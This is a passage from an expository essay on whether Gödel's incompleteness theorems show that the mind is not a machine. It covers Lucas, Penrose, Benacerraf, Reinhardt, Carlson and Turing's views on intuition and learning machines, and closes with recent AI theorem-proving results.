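If Penrose is right, the brain must do something that no Turing machine can do, which raises the question of how much more it must do. Turing introduced the *oracle machine*, a Turing machine connected to a black box, the oracle, that correctly answers questions no Turing machine can settle in general. In the simplest case, the oracle determines whether any given Turing machine eventually halts on any given number. The instructions can then include a command such as "if machine p halts on q, do this;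 if it does not, do that". Nobody knows how to build such a device, but its abilities are mathematically well defined.

This oracle machine can list every ordinary program that never halts, so nobody can outdo it on statements of that type. But the same difficulty arises with programs that consult the oracle. If a machine with this oracle lists only true statements of the form "oracle program p never halts", the same construction yields another true statement of this form that the machine does not list. A more powerful, second-order oracle could determine which of these programs halt, but not which programs halt when they use the second-order oracle. Each higher-order oracle has the same limitation, so the sequence never ends.

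Anyone who believes that people outdo every Turing machine by seeing the truth of its Gödel sentence should therefore believe that people outdo these machines too. Copeland points to a passage in *Shadows of the Mind*, in a chapter on quantum theory and the brain, where Penrose admits that his arguments work against oracle machines "almost without change". Penrose called this conclusion "rather alarming", because it suggests that the laws of physics must go beyond every computable level of oracle machine. He said that he would not blame readers who felt that his argument had now lost its last vestige of credibility.

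He suggested that people could differ from every oracle machine without being more powerful than all of them, or even able to solve every case of the ordinary halting problem. "Physical laws could perhaps lead to something that is just different," he wrote. People might be able to solve some problems from a high level but not others from a low one.

Copeland replies that the argument would apply there as well. Some oracle machine can solve exactly the problems that people can solve, since an oracle can be defined as giving the answers that people would give. If the argument shows that people differ from every oracle machine, it also shows that they cannot do exactly what they can do. Lucas might have been content with a mind that no description fits, as he believed that no scientific enquiry could exhaust it. But Penrose wanted a scientific theory of the mind, and a theory that states what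 people can do would describe one of these machines.

Penrose can avoid the absurdity by returning to his exact conclusion. People might have the same abilities as a certain oracle machine, provided they cannot know that all its answers are correct. But a mechanist can make the same claim about an ordinary Turing machine.

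## The mind as a machine that cannot identify its own program

Someone who accepts Penrose's exact conclusion can still be a mechanist. According to Chalmers, a supporter of artificial intelligence would naturally hold that some sound formal system captures our mathematical powers but, like Post's machine-man, cannot demonstrate its own soundness. On this view, the incompleteness theorems limit what idealised mathematicians can know about themselves, but such mathematicians may still be Turing machines.

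### Benacerraf's reconstruction of Lucas

Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, rebuilt Lucas's argument in twenty steps to find out what it assumes besides Gödel's theorems. He wrote in the first person, but the argument is easier to follow if it is about someone else, whom we can call Ada. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Ada can prove only truths, because that is what "prove" means here. Let S* be everything that follows logically from what she can prove. All of S* is true, so S* is consistent.
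2. Step 1 is itself a proof, and Ada can follow it. So she can prove that S* is consistent, and that any set of statements contained in S* is consistent too.
3. Suppose that a machine M meets three conditions. (a) Ada can prove that M's output includes basic arithmetic. (b) Ada can prove that S* contains M's output. (c) M's output includes all of S*.
4. By step 2 and (b), Ada can prove that M's output is consistent. Since she has M's program and can prove (a), she can also prove the arithmetical sentence Con(M), which expresses this.
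5. Con(M) therefore belongs to S*, so by (c) M lists it.
6. By the second incompleteness theorem, M's output is inconsistent. By (b), S* contains that output, so S* is inconsistent too, which contradicts step 1.

So no machine meets all three conditions. Lucas concluded that (c) is false of every machine. Benacerraf replied that (c) could be true of some machine, provided Ada cannot prove both (a) and (b) about it. She might be a Turing machine whose program is too complex for her to discover.

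Step 4 depends on how Ada identifies the machine. Suppose she knows M only as "the machine that lists everything in S*". She can tell that M is consistent, because S* is, but she cannot write down Con(M), because that sentence has to include M's program. Benacerraf saw no reason why someone who could only watch a machine's output should be able to work out its program. Working it out may be even harder when the machine is oneself. Benacerraf wrote that if he was a Turing machine, his "very nature" barred him from obeying Socrates' instruction to know himself.

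The same limit applies to copies of Ada. If an engineer showed her the program of a robot that can prove exactly what she can, she could not prove both (a) and (b) about it, even if nobody told her it was a copy. One person who heard this from Benacerraf concluded that psychology as we know it is impossible. Benacerraf declined to take sides, but the conclusion seems much too strong, since psychologists support their theories with evidence, not by proving them as theorems.

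### Lucas's answer

Benacerraf had also imagined a machine called Maud, who proves that if she is consistent, her Gödel sentence is true. Maud then convinces herself informally that the sentence is true, without counting this as a proof. Lucas answered that a machine's convictions come from its program just as its proofs do, so they also belong to some formal system. He was right, but his point does not affect the argument about Ada, which covers everything she can prove by any means.

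Lucas mainly complained that Benacerraf had left mechanism without content by refusing to specify a machine. "I did not need the mechanist to tell me that I am I," he wrote. He thought mechanism was worrying only if someone could in principle know his program and use it to predict what he would do.

If some machine matches human mathematical reasoning, then by Gödel's disjunction there are Diophantine problems that no human could ever solve, even if nobody can identify the machine. The claim that such a machine exists would also be false if people could recognise every program that never halts.

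Lucas also made a more technical charge, that Benacerraf's mechanist is *ω-inconsistent*. A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property but also proves, of each particular number, that it lacks the property. Similarly, the mechanist claims that some program matches Lucas, but Lucas thought he could show, of each particular program, that it does not. Once the mechanist named a program, Lucas would check whether its output included basic arithmetic and contained only statements he could prove himself. If the program passed, he would know that it had passed, and Benacerraf's contradiction would follow.

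It is hard to see how Lucas could always carry out this check. He would have to recognise every program that never halts, as he would to apply Lewis's rule, because the mechanist could name a machine that adds any statement of the form "p never halts" to the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added, a system that nobody knew to be consistent when he wrote in 2018.

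Without this ability, Lucas can say of some programs only that they would not match him if he could prove their output correct. A mechanist can accept this about every program and still believe that one of them matches Lucas.

### Gödel's concession to Wang

Gödel conceded in the Gibbs lecture that a finite rule might produce all our evident axioms. He added that the mind would then be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning", and that people would mistake this inability for a sign that the mind is boundless. Each new axiom they recognised would seem to take them beyond any fixed rule.

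Gödel went further in a remark that Wang published in 1974. He accepted that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition may exist and "even be empirically discoverable", although nobody could prove the equivalence. In a later version, which Koellner quotes, Gödel told Wang that in such a case either "we do not know the exact specification of the computer" or we do not know that it works correctly. He considered this case highly unlikely, but for reasons other than the incompleteness theorems.

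If neuroscientists derived a program from a detailed map of the brain, and for decades its results agreed with everything mathematicians proved, they would have good empirical evidence that the program matched human mathematical ability. Raatikainen points out that a mechanist could have inductive reasons of this kind for naming a particular system, and inductive reasons for believing that the system is consistent. Gödel's theorems rule out only the claim to know both things with mathematical certainty.

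The program is supposed to match only what people can prove mathematically. A mathematician who saw this evidence might come to believe that the program was consistent, a statement the program never lists, but this belief would rest on experiments, so it would not show a mismatch.

Knowing that some machine matches us would not give us a method for finding it. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, derives this from Rice's theorem, which implies that no machine can decide, for every program, whether that program outputs exactly the statements people can prove. Someone could still find a matching program by luck or by studying the brain.

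### A logic of what is knowable

Benacerraf's argument relies on Ada's reasoning about what she can prove, and he showed in an appendix that such reasoning can lead to a contradiction. Suppose "Ada can prove it" is a property of the code numbers of sentences, which arithmetical formulas can mention. Gödel's method then lets us construct a sentence N equivalent to "Ada cannot prove N". If she could prove N, it would be true, and so she could not prove it. Therefore she cannot prove N. But this conclusion is equivalent to N, and Ada can follow the reasoning we used to prove it, so she can prove N.

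This contradiction does not involve a machine or any assumption about mechanism. Benacerraf admitted that it cast serious doubt on his own result, and left the analysis for another paper.

Logicians later avoided this paradox by treating "knowable" as an *operator*, which attaches directly to a statement, as "not" does, and does not express a property of code numbers. One therefore cannot construct N in the same way. Reinhardt (1985), in *The consistency of a variant of Church's Thesis with an axiomatic theory*, added an operator for "intuitively provable" to the language of arithmetic. Koellner writes this operator as K, which is unrelated to Post's creative set K. We can read Kφ as "an idealised mathematician could know φ with mathematical certainty". A statement φ is absolutely undecidable if neither Kφ nor K¬φ holds.

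*Epistemic arithmetic* consists of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, with induction extended to formulas that contain K, and four kinds of axiom about K:

- Kφ, if φ is a truth of logic.
- (K(φ → ψ) ∧ Kφ) → Kψ. Whatever follows from knowable statements is knowable.
- Kφ → φ. Whatever is knowable is true.
- Kφ → KKφ. If something is knowable, it is knowable that it is knowable.

All these axioms are knowable. In particular, K(Kφ → φ) is an axiom, so the idealised mathematician knows that whatever is knowable is true.

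No actual person satisfies these conditions, and Koellner does not claim that they are the right ones for human knowledge. He grants them because the arguments of Lucas and Penrose require a powerful mind. If even these conditions do not refute mechanism, weaker ones will not either.

Three claims are easy to confuse when stated in ordinary language. Let K be the set of knowable arithmetical statements, and let Wₑ be the output of machine number e. Then "K = Wₑ" means that machine e lists exactly the knowable arithmetical statements.

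| In symbols | In words | Reinhardt's name |
|---|---|---|
| ∃e (K = Wₑ) | Some machine lists exactly what is knowable. | Weak mechanistic thesis |
| K∃e (K = Wₑ) | It is knowable that some machine lists exactly what is knowable. | Strong mechanistic thesis |
| ∃e K(K = Wₑ) | There is a particular machine of which it is knowable that it lists exactly what is knowable. | Super strong mechanistic thesis |

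The strong and super strong theses differ only in the order of K and ∃e, but the order matters. Before a raffle, for example, everyone knows that some ticket will win, but nobody knows which one.

### Why the mathematician cannot know which machine it is

Reinhardt proved that the super strong thesis contradicts epistemic arithmetic. His proof uses an idea similar to Benacerraf's, and we can present it with the kind of program used earlier to show that every machine misses some truth.

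Suppose it is knowable that machine e lists exactly what is knowable. Let d be a program that searches the output of machine e for the statement "d never halts" and halts if it finds it. The idealised mathematician can reason as follows:

1. Suppose d halts. Then machine e lists "d never halts".
2. Machine e lists only what is knowable, so "d never halts" is knowable.
3. Whatever is knowable is true, so d never halts, which contradicts the supposition.
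4. Therefore d never halts.

Every premise of this reasoning is knowable, so its conclusion, that d never halts, is knowable too. But machine e lists everything knowable, so it lists "d never halts". The program d then finds this statement and halts, which contradicts the conclusion.

The mathematician must know that machine e lists only knowable statements, because step 2 uses this fact. Machine e must also list all knowable statements, but the mathematician need not know that it does. This is why Benacerraf required Ada to be able to prove (b) but did not require the same for (c).

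The argument is another form of the paradox about N. Treating K as an operator had prevented us from expressing "knowable" as a property of code numbers. But if the mathematician knows that machine e lists exactly what is knowable, then "machine e lists it" expresses this property in ordinary arithmetic, and the paradox returns. Knowing only that some machine does this doesn't give the mathematician a particular program from which to construct d.

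### Carlson's proof

Reinhardt also proved that the weak thesis is consistent with epistemic arithmetic, and he conjectured that a stronger version is too. Carlson (2000) proved this conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis*. An idealised mathematician who satisfies all the axioms could therefore be a Turing machine, and could even know this.

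A set of axioms is consistent if some interpretation makes all of them true. The obvious approach here is to choose a formal system Σ and interpret Kφ ("φ is knowable") as "Σ proves φ". A machine can list the theorems of Σ, so under this interpretation some machine lists exactly what is knowable. Including this fact among the axioms of Σ makes it knowable.

It is hard to verify that Kφ → φ is always true, which now means that everything Σ proves is true. The usual first step would be to check the axioms of Σ, but these include Kφ → φ itself, because the mathematician is supposed to know it. Checking the axioms therefore requires already knowing that Σ proves only truths. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) identifies this knowledge of one's own truthfulness as the reason Carlson's proof took so much work.

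Carlson avoided the circularity by using *ordinals*, which extend the whole numbers so that counting can continue after infinitely many steps. Roughly, he divided what is knowable into stages numbered by ordinals. The axioms at each stage refer only to knowledge from earlier stages, so the stages can be verified in order. He then had to merge them into a single notion of knowledge, for which he used deep results about the structure of the ordinals.

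Carlson's result also answers Lucas's charge of ω-inconsistency. His machine knows only truths, including that some machine lists exactly what it knows. It therefore cannot also know, of each particular machine, that this machine does not list exactly those things, because then something it knew would be false. So someone can believe they are a machine, without knowing which one, and not be ω-inconsistent.

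However, Carlson constructed his machine for the proof, and it is not a model of a human brain or of how anyone does mathematics. His proof shows that the axioms about K do not rule out mechanism, but it gives no evidence that human beings actually are machines.

An opponent of mechanism could look for a further principle about human knowledge that no machine satisfies. Koellner thinks the axioms about K, together with standard axioms about truth, cover everything that Lucas assumed and that Penrose assumed in his first argument. If he is right, neither argument can work without a new premise. But the axioms might also be wrong about us. For example, assuming that mathematicians know all their knowable statements to be true is much stronger than assuming that those statements are true.

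### A machine that knows its own code

The two main premises of Reinhardt's refutation are that the mathematician knows which machine it is and that it knows that whatever it can know is true. Carlson's machine satisfies the second premise but not the first. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a machine that satisfies the first but not the second. It lists only truths, including which program it runs, but does not know in general that what it lists is true.

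The machine reasons from Peano arithmetic, the rules for deriving one piece of knowledge from another, and an axiom that its code is n. It is not obvious that such an axiom can be correct, because changing the number in the axiom also changes the program, and so its code. For each n, let f(n) be the code of a program that lists everything that follows when the axiom gives the number n. A theorem of Kleene guarantees that for some n, program n and program f(n) have the same output. Program n therefore lists everything that follows when the axiom gives the number n, which is its own code, so the axiom is correct.

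This machine is much easier to construct than Carlson's. Its axioms do not include the general principle that whatever it knows is true, so one can show without circular reasoning that they are all true. Everything the machine lists is therefore true as well.

If we construct the program d from this machine's code, we can prove that d never halts, because we know that the machine lists only truths. The machine can derive that if d halts, then the machine knows "d never halts". But it cannot conclude that d never halts, because it does not know that this statement must be true if the machine knows it.

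Carlson's machine does not know its exact specification, and Alexander's does not know that it works correctly, which are the two alternatives that Gödel gave Wang. Benacerraf's conclusion that a machine could not know itself was therefore slightly too strong. He had assumed that Ada can prove the consistency of everything that follows from what she can prove. If she cannot, she may be able to find out exactly which program she is.

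Alexander also reports that there is an endless series of machines M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each machine knows the exact code of every machine in the series, including its own, and knows that all the machines before it list only truths. So M₁ can prove the Gödel sentence of M₀, M₂ can prove those of M₀ and M₁, and so on, even though all of them are machines. But if the machines also know some elementary facts about ordinals, there is no endless series in which each machine knows that the next one lists only truths.

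### Adding truth to the system

Gödel's disjunction is about all mathematical statements at once, since it includes the possibility that *some* true statement is absolutely undecidable. Epistemic arithmetic cannot express this directly, because K attaches only to particular statements. Reinhardt therefore added a truth predicate T, which lets one generalise by considering whether sentences of the form "it is knowable that φ" are true. To avoid the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"), T is *typed*, meaning that it applies only to sentences that do not contain T.

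In this extended system, which Koellner calls EAT, one can prove the disjunction. This gives a precise sense to Gödel's claim that it was a mathematically established fact. But one cannot prove either half, as two very different interpretations of K make clear:

- If "knowable" means "provable in a suitable formal system", as in the interpretations of Reinhardt and Carlson, some machine lists everything knowable. There are then absolutely undecidable statements of arithmetic.
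- If "knowable" simply means "true", all the axioms about K still hold. Every statement of arithmetic or its negation is then knowable, so none is absolutely undecidable. But no machine lists everything knowable, because no machine lists exactly the truths of arithmetic.

Each half of the disjunction is true under one interpretation and false under the other, so EAT can neither prove nor refute either half. The axioms are therefore compatible with a mathematician who is a machine and with one who knows every truth of arithmetic, which is why they reveal so little about actual people.

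An *untyped* truth predicate can apply to sentences that contain it. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, needed one to express Penrose's second argument. He combined axioms about K with a theory of truth by Solomon Feferman, in which the usual principles about truth apply only to sentences with a determinate truth value, which paradoxical sentences lack. In the resulting system, DTK, K can again be a predicate that treats knowability as a property of code numbers, without reviving Benacerraf's paradox.

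This was a chance to test Gödel's hope that solving the paradoxes would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. According to Cheng, Koellner showed that DTK is consistent and proves the disjunction, but can neither prove nor refute either half, even for statements of arithmetic alone. Koellner also found that Penrose's second argument fails in this system. *Analysis of Penrose's second argument formalised in DTK system* (Corradini and Galvan, 2022) disputes his rejection of some of the argument's steps. There are several other untyped theories of truth, and logicians disagree about which is best, so one of them may yet fulfil Gödel's hope.

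Koellner goes further, suggesting that "the mind cannot be mechanised" may itself be absolutely undecidable, unless the idea of an idealised mind is too vague for the statement to be true or false. The failure of one system to settle a question is weak evidence for this, since mathematicians often settle questions by adopting stronger axioms. Koellner's case also depends on his judgement that no plausible principle now in sight would help settle the question. Someone who disagrees would have to propose a new principle about what people can know, and give a reason to believe it that does not assume the mind surpasses every machine.

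## Turing: intuition, changing methods and machines that learn

Benacerraf, Reinhardt and Carlson asked whether the idealised mathematician could be one machine with one program. Turing was more interested in how mathematicians get from one method to a better one. He first discussed this at length in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938), his doctoral thesis at Princeton, which appeared in a journal the following year.

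### Intuition and ingenuity

In the thesis, Turing described mathematical reasoning "rather schematically" as a combination of two faculties. *Intuition* is the ability to make spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning. *Ingenuity* is the ability to arrange propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that the intuitive steps in an argument are too simple for anyone to doubt seriously.

For example, people may judge intuitively that every whole number breaks down into primes in only one way, as 60 does into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. A detailed proof leads to the same conclusion. Its readers still need intuition to see that each step is correct, but these judgements are less open to criticism than the original one. Turing thought that intuitive judgements are often but not always correct, and he declined to explain intuition further. In a footnote he admitted leaving out the most important faculty,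 the one that distinguishes interesting topics from others.

A formal system reduces the need for intuition. Mathematicians use intuition to accept the rules, then mainly need ingenuity to choose the permitted steps that lead to the proof they want. Turing wrote that before Gödel, some people thought a finite number of rules could replace all the intuitive judgements of mathematics. The incompleteness theorems showed that this was impossible. Whatever rules people adopt, some truths do not follow from them, and accepting a new axiom takes a further judgement.

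Turing himself went "to the opposite extreme" and eliminated ingenuity. Since a machine can list all the theorems of a formal system, anyone who wants a proof can wait for it to turn up. In this way, he wrote, "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Intuition is still needed to accept the system. Turing designed his ordinal logics, which are sequences of stronger and stronger systems, to show exactly which steps used intuition and which were mechanical.

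Both sides of the dispute about mechanism can agree that a machine with unlimited time needs no ingenuity, but they disagree about whether a machine could also supply the intuition. The thesis does not settle this, because Turing did not say what happens in mathematicians' minds or brains when they make an intuitive judgement.

### The letters to Newman

Turing returned to the subject in letters to Newman. The Turing Archive at King's College, Cambridge, holds several of them, some written at King's and others at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre where he worked during the war. Turing's student Robin Gandy dated them to 1940, adding a question mark in one case.

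In a letter that Copeland quotes, Turing concluded from the results about incompleteness and unsolvability that one cannot expect to find a method for deciding what a system proves, or expect any system to cover all possible methods of proof. He wrote that people find a proof by hitting on one and then checking it, and that the second conclusion means they need many methods of checking. Turing described incompleteness in terms of the methods a system leaves out, whereas logicians usually describe it in terms of the truths a system fails to prove.

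In another letter, Turing called Newman "much more radically Hilbertian" than himself. Newman had suggested that the point of formal logic was to find proofs that a machine could check. Turing replied that if Newman meant one fixed machine, people would have to resign themselves to never solving some problems. He preferred to imagine many machines, each allowing a different set of proofs. By choosing a suitable machine, he argued, people can approximate truth by provability "as well as you please", but the choice requires intuition. At the end of the letter, in Copeland's collection *The Essential Turing* (2004), he added that one can also look for the proof directly, which requires intuition too.

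Turing was right that some machine will always do better, but it may be very hard to tell which one. Suppose Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes an arithmetical statement S. One machine adds S to the axioms, and another adds the negation of S. If the Peano axioms are true, exactly one of these machines starts from true axioms. To choose it, a mathematician has to judge whether S is true, which was the original problem.

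### The mathematical objection

After the war Turing wanted to build machines that could think, so he had to answer the objection that incompleteness makes this impossible. He stated the objection several times, with varying confidence. In a 1947 lecture, he said that a machine for deciding which formulas a system proves must sometimes fail to answer, but that a mathematician "would search around and find new methods of proof", and so ought eventually to reach a decision about any given formula. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he said only that human intelligence "seems to be able" to find more and more powerful methods.

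Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* describes a type of question that a machine must fail on. Someone specifies a second machine and asks the first whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to any question. To see how this can trap a machine M, let N be a machine that responds to every question in the same way. It runs M on the question "Will N ever answer 'Yes'?" and answers "Yes" only if M answers "No". There are three possibilities:

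- If M answers "No", then N answers "Yes", so M is wrong.
- If M answers "Yes", then N never answers "Yes", so M is wrong again.
- If M does not answer, then N never answers "Yes". The correct answer is "No", but M has failed to give it.

Turing's "short answer" to the objection was that although every particular machine has limits, people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. Without that proof, the objection does not refute mechanism. Gödel's argument has the same gap, because it needs the unproven premise that people can solve every Diophantine problem.

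But Turing did not think the objection could be dismissed so lightly, and he seems to have had some sympathy with it. In a lecture in about 1951, he said that any theorem-proving machine will fail to answer in some cases where "a mathematician would be able to". Taken literally, this is the kind of assertion he had criticised a year earlier. Perhaps he meant only that people, who learn, will do better than any machine whose methods stay the same. This would leave open whether people can do better than a machine that also learns.

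### Machines that make mistakes

When Turing stated the objection in 1948, he wrote that the machine must sometimes fail to answer if "one is not willing to tolerate an occasional wrong result". In the example of M and N, M could answer every question of this type if it were allowed to be wrong about some of them. So the limits apply only to machines that must never be wrong, and nobody requires this of mathematicians.

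The mathematician and Turing biographer Andrew Hodges considers this the core of Turing's post-war reply. In *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, Hodges (2000) explains that people and machines are on a par because both make mistakes, and that the Gödelian argument does not apply once infallibility is "off the agenda". He sees an early sign of this in Turing's 1946 proposal for a computer, which mentions mistakes in a remark about intelligent chess-playing.

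Allowing mistakes is too easy a solution on its own, since even a machine that tosses a coin can answer every question if it is allowed to be wrong. Turing made the better point that searching for new methods brings a risk of mistakes. In his lecture of about 1951, he called this danger "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power of sometimes finding an entirely new method. Someone who uses only methods known to be safe avoids the danger but will not discover much. A learner can try a method, notice when it gives bad results, and correct it.

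The discussion of Lucas introduced a guessing machine suggested by Rogers's idea. It eventually corrects all its mistakes and so does better than any machine that never makes one, but its guesses cannot replace proofs.

Turing's reply works well as a comparison between machines and actual mathematicians, but it does not affect Gödel's argument about subjective mathematics, which by definition contains only truths. An opponent could also claim that mathematicians eventually catch all their mistakes, and that only their corrected results count. A machine that printed exactly those results would print only truths, so the incompleteness theorems would apply to it again.

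### How a machine might learn

In the 1947 lecture, Turing suggested that a machine could learn from experience by changing its own instructions, which after some time "would have altered out of all recognition". Learning does not by itself remove the limits. If the machine works alone and changes its instructions according to a fixed rule, its original program determines everything it will ever prove. But Turing did not expect a learning machine to work alone.

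In the 1948 report, which Sieg quotes, Turing wrote that an infant's mind needs both *discipline* and *initiative* to become intelligent. A universal machine already has discipline, because it follows whatever instructions it receives. Initiative is whatever else intelligence requires, which Turing said would have to serve as a definition. The task was to discover the nature of "this residue" in people and try to copy it in machines. This hardly explains initiative, but it turns the question about intuition into something engineers can work on. Turing sketched networks of simple logical elements that a teacher could train, so that a programmer would not have to plan everything the networks did.

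Turing also thought that people depend on one another for new methods. "The isolated man does not develop any intellectual power," he wrote. People spend their first twenty years absorbing other people's techniques, and may then make a few discoveries to pass on. He therefore regarded the search for new techniques as the work of the whole community. He called this a cultural search, as distinct from intellectual searches, such as looking through possible proofs, which an individual brain can carry out.

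Comparing a mathematician with a solitary machine is rather unfair, because a mathematician's abilities depend on teachers and colleagues as well as on their own brain. Someone who had to invent all of mathematics alone would not get very far. A machine could also learn from people, and its abilities would then depend on its teachers as well as on its original program. But to argue that the whole community of mathematicians surpasses every machine, one would have to show that no single machine could prove everything those mathematicians could ever prove between them.

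In the lecture of about 1951, Turing recommended adding a "random element", so that the machine's experiences would not completely determine its behaviour. Copeland suggests that Turing might have thought randomness could make the development of new methods uncomputable. Hodges objects that Turing's examples suggest a computable sequence, such as the digits of π, would do just as well. If so, the random element is only a practical aid to searching and does not let the machine do anything a Turing machine cannot.

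### A different machine at each stage

Copeland combines these texts into what he calls the *multi-machine picture of mind*. On this view, a mind is equivalent to some Turing machine at each stage of its development, but becomes equivalent to a different one when it learns a new method of proof. He set out this reading in a 2008 talk, and he and Shagrir returned to the subject in *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind* (2013).

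Suppose a mathematician can at first prove exactly what the machine T₁ proves. She then accepts a new axiom and becomes equivalent to a stronger machine, T₂. Lucas would say that she is not T₁, because she can now prove something that T₁ cannot. On Copeland's reading, this is true but shows only that she has changed. Turing made a similar point in 1950, when he wrote that people might outdo any particular machine, but that another machine might outdo those people.

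This reading also allows a different response to Reinhardt's theorem that an idealised mathematician cannot know which machine it is. Suppose someone convinces our mathematician that T₁ listed exactly what she could prove until now, and that all of it was true. She can then prove the Gödel sentence of T₁, so learning which machine she was equivalent to means she is no longer equivalent to it.

However, the multi-machine picture does not imply mechanism, which requires a single machine to output everything that the idealised mathematician could prove at any stage. Copeland points out that if people can eventually settle every mathematical question, no computable function maps each stage to its machine. He regards it as an open question whether they can. Someone who accepts the picture can therefore believe that the mind is a machine at every moment without taking a position on mechanism.

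It is also not obvious what a stage is. Any actual person proves only finitely many theorems before learning something new, so saying that she is equivalent to T₁ must mean that she would prove everything T₁ proves if she went on for ever with her present methods. But mathematicians often adapt a method while using it, so there may be no definite point at which they switch from an old method to a new one.

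The picture is a plausible interpretation of Turing, but it goes further than what he wrote. He never wrote that a mind is a series of Turing machines. His letter to Newman is about choosing between systems of proof, and the remark from 1950 compares people with machines. Copeland often has to say what Turing "might have said". Copeland's reading does explain why Turing thought learning was so important to answering the objection.

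### Whether Turing changed his mind

If intuition chooses the next machine, it matters whether Turing thought intuition was itself mechanical. Andrew Hodges believes that Turing changed his mind about this. On his account, Turing was open in 1938 to the idea that people do something no Turing machine can do when they have an intuition, but abandoned it in about 1941. By then he was in charge of deciphering the German navy's Enigma messages and had seen mechanical methods do better than human guessing and judgement. He began to talk to his colleagues about machines that modify their own rules, and to use the word "brain". Hodges thinks that when Turing designed a computer in 1945, he was more interested in simulating the brain than in practical uses.

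Valor Yébenes (2024), in *Alan Turing and the origin of artificial intelligence*, also traces Turing's interest in simulating human thought to the machines he built for codebreaking. Hodges had previously dated the change to 1936, so his case depends more on what seems psychologically likely than on any particular statement by Turing.

Copeland answers that there is "no textual evidence whatever" for a change of view. He asked the mathematician Peter Hilton, a wartime colleague and close friend of Turing's, who replied that if Turing's thinking was undergoing such a dramatic change, "he concealed the fact very effectively". Hilton also disliked Hodges's suggestion that people working on naval Enigma had carried out mechanical methods "unthinkingly". Copeland thinks that Turing's later work on learning developed his earlier ideas and doesn't conflict with anything he wrote in 1936 or 1938.

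Copeland also cites the letters to Newman as evidence against a change. The letters show that Turing was already thinking about many machines, but they probably date from 1940. Hodges puts the turning point in about 1941, so they cannot show what Turing came to believe afterwards.

Copeland seems to be right that the texts do not establish a change of belief. Turing refused to explain intuition in his thesis, so he did not commit himself to the view that it was uncomputable. His aims did change. In 1938 he took intuition for granted and studied what people could prove with its help, while after the war he looked for ways to make machines do the same job.

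Hodges himself emphasises that Turing was also not certain after the war that he had answered the objection. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing said that a universal machine can imitate the brain only if the brain's behaviour is in principle predictable by calculation. He mentioned an argument by the physicist Arthur Eddington that quantum mechanics makes such prediction impossible. In a popular article of 1954, he concluded from Gödel's theorem that formal systems need to be supplemented with "common sense". Hodges finds this rather lame, since it leaves open how a machine could acquire it.

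### Evidence from theorem-proving systems

Machines that learn to prove theorems now exist. Runge (2026), in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, writes that AI systems have become better than the best human mathematicians at proving and checking results. He traces this to early programs such as the Logic Theorist of 1956, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. Its programmers wrote its rules of thumb by hand, whereas today's systems learn theirs from existing mathematics. Runge concludes that part of what Turing called intuition can be learned, but leaves open whether all of it can.

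By Turing's definitions, much of what these systems learn is ingenuity. His example of ingenuity was choosing the most profitable steps in a formal proof, which is what a learned prover does. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Runge also discusses, Gödel asked how long it would take a machine to replace ingenuity, and specifically how quickly the time needed to find a proof grows with the proof's length. If it grew only in proportion to the length or its square, he thought, a machine could completely replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. Nobody has settled this in general, but learned provers can find many proofs that would take far too long to find by exhaustive search alone.

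Runge's claim about intuition is more convincing for systems that also reason in ordinary language. Such a system may judge that a statement is true or a step is valid without writing out its reasons. These judgements resemble intuition as Turing described it, and like intuition they are sometimes wrong.

A result from July 2026 shows how far machines can now go beyond patient searching. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, concerns which polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable disproved it in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is very quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

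In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a kind of algorithm computer scientists had sought for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Khanna and his colleagues wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they verified, simplified and clarified them.

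Neither result decides whether mechanism is true. Because the counterexample takes only a finite calculation to check, Turing's patient machine would eventually have found it by trying one candidate after another. Proving the algorithm correct takes only ordinary mathematics and no new axioms, but the dispute about mechanism is mainly about truths that require new axioms. It would be more relevant evidence if a machine proposed a new axiom of infinity and gave reasons that convinced set theorists it was true.

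Even a long series of such successes could not prove mechanism, because mechanism is a claim about everything people could ever prove. A machine that had proved every theorem mathematicians have proved so far might still be unable to prove the next one. Failures would not refute mechanism either, since a different machine might succeed.

Finite evidence is much more useful against the claim that machines can never have a particular kind of insight, because one clear example is enough to refute it. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), Aaronson considers the idea that AI depends on self-reference, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had made central to intelligence in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Penrose thought that people can understand something about self-reference and Gödel's theorem that no program could capture. Aaronson points out that nobody had to build self-reference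 into today's AI systems. They can discuss Gödel's theorem and themselves better than most people can, and they gained this ability as a by-product of the same training that taught them about everything else.

This is good evidence that a machine does not need a special mechanism for self-reference to reason about Gödel's theorem. It is weaker evidence against Penrose's exact conclusion, that mathematicians do not use an algorithm they could know to be sound, because a system can explain Gödel's theorem very well without knowing whether its own reasoning is sound.

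*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2026) makes a more recent claim about the limits of machines, concerning new concepts. Its example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying out arrangements reveals very little, because each failure rules out only one. But each domino covers one square of each colour, and the removed corners have the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement works. Someone who starts with an uncoloured board has to think of colouring it.

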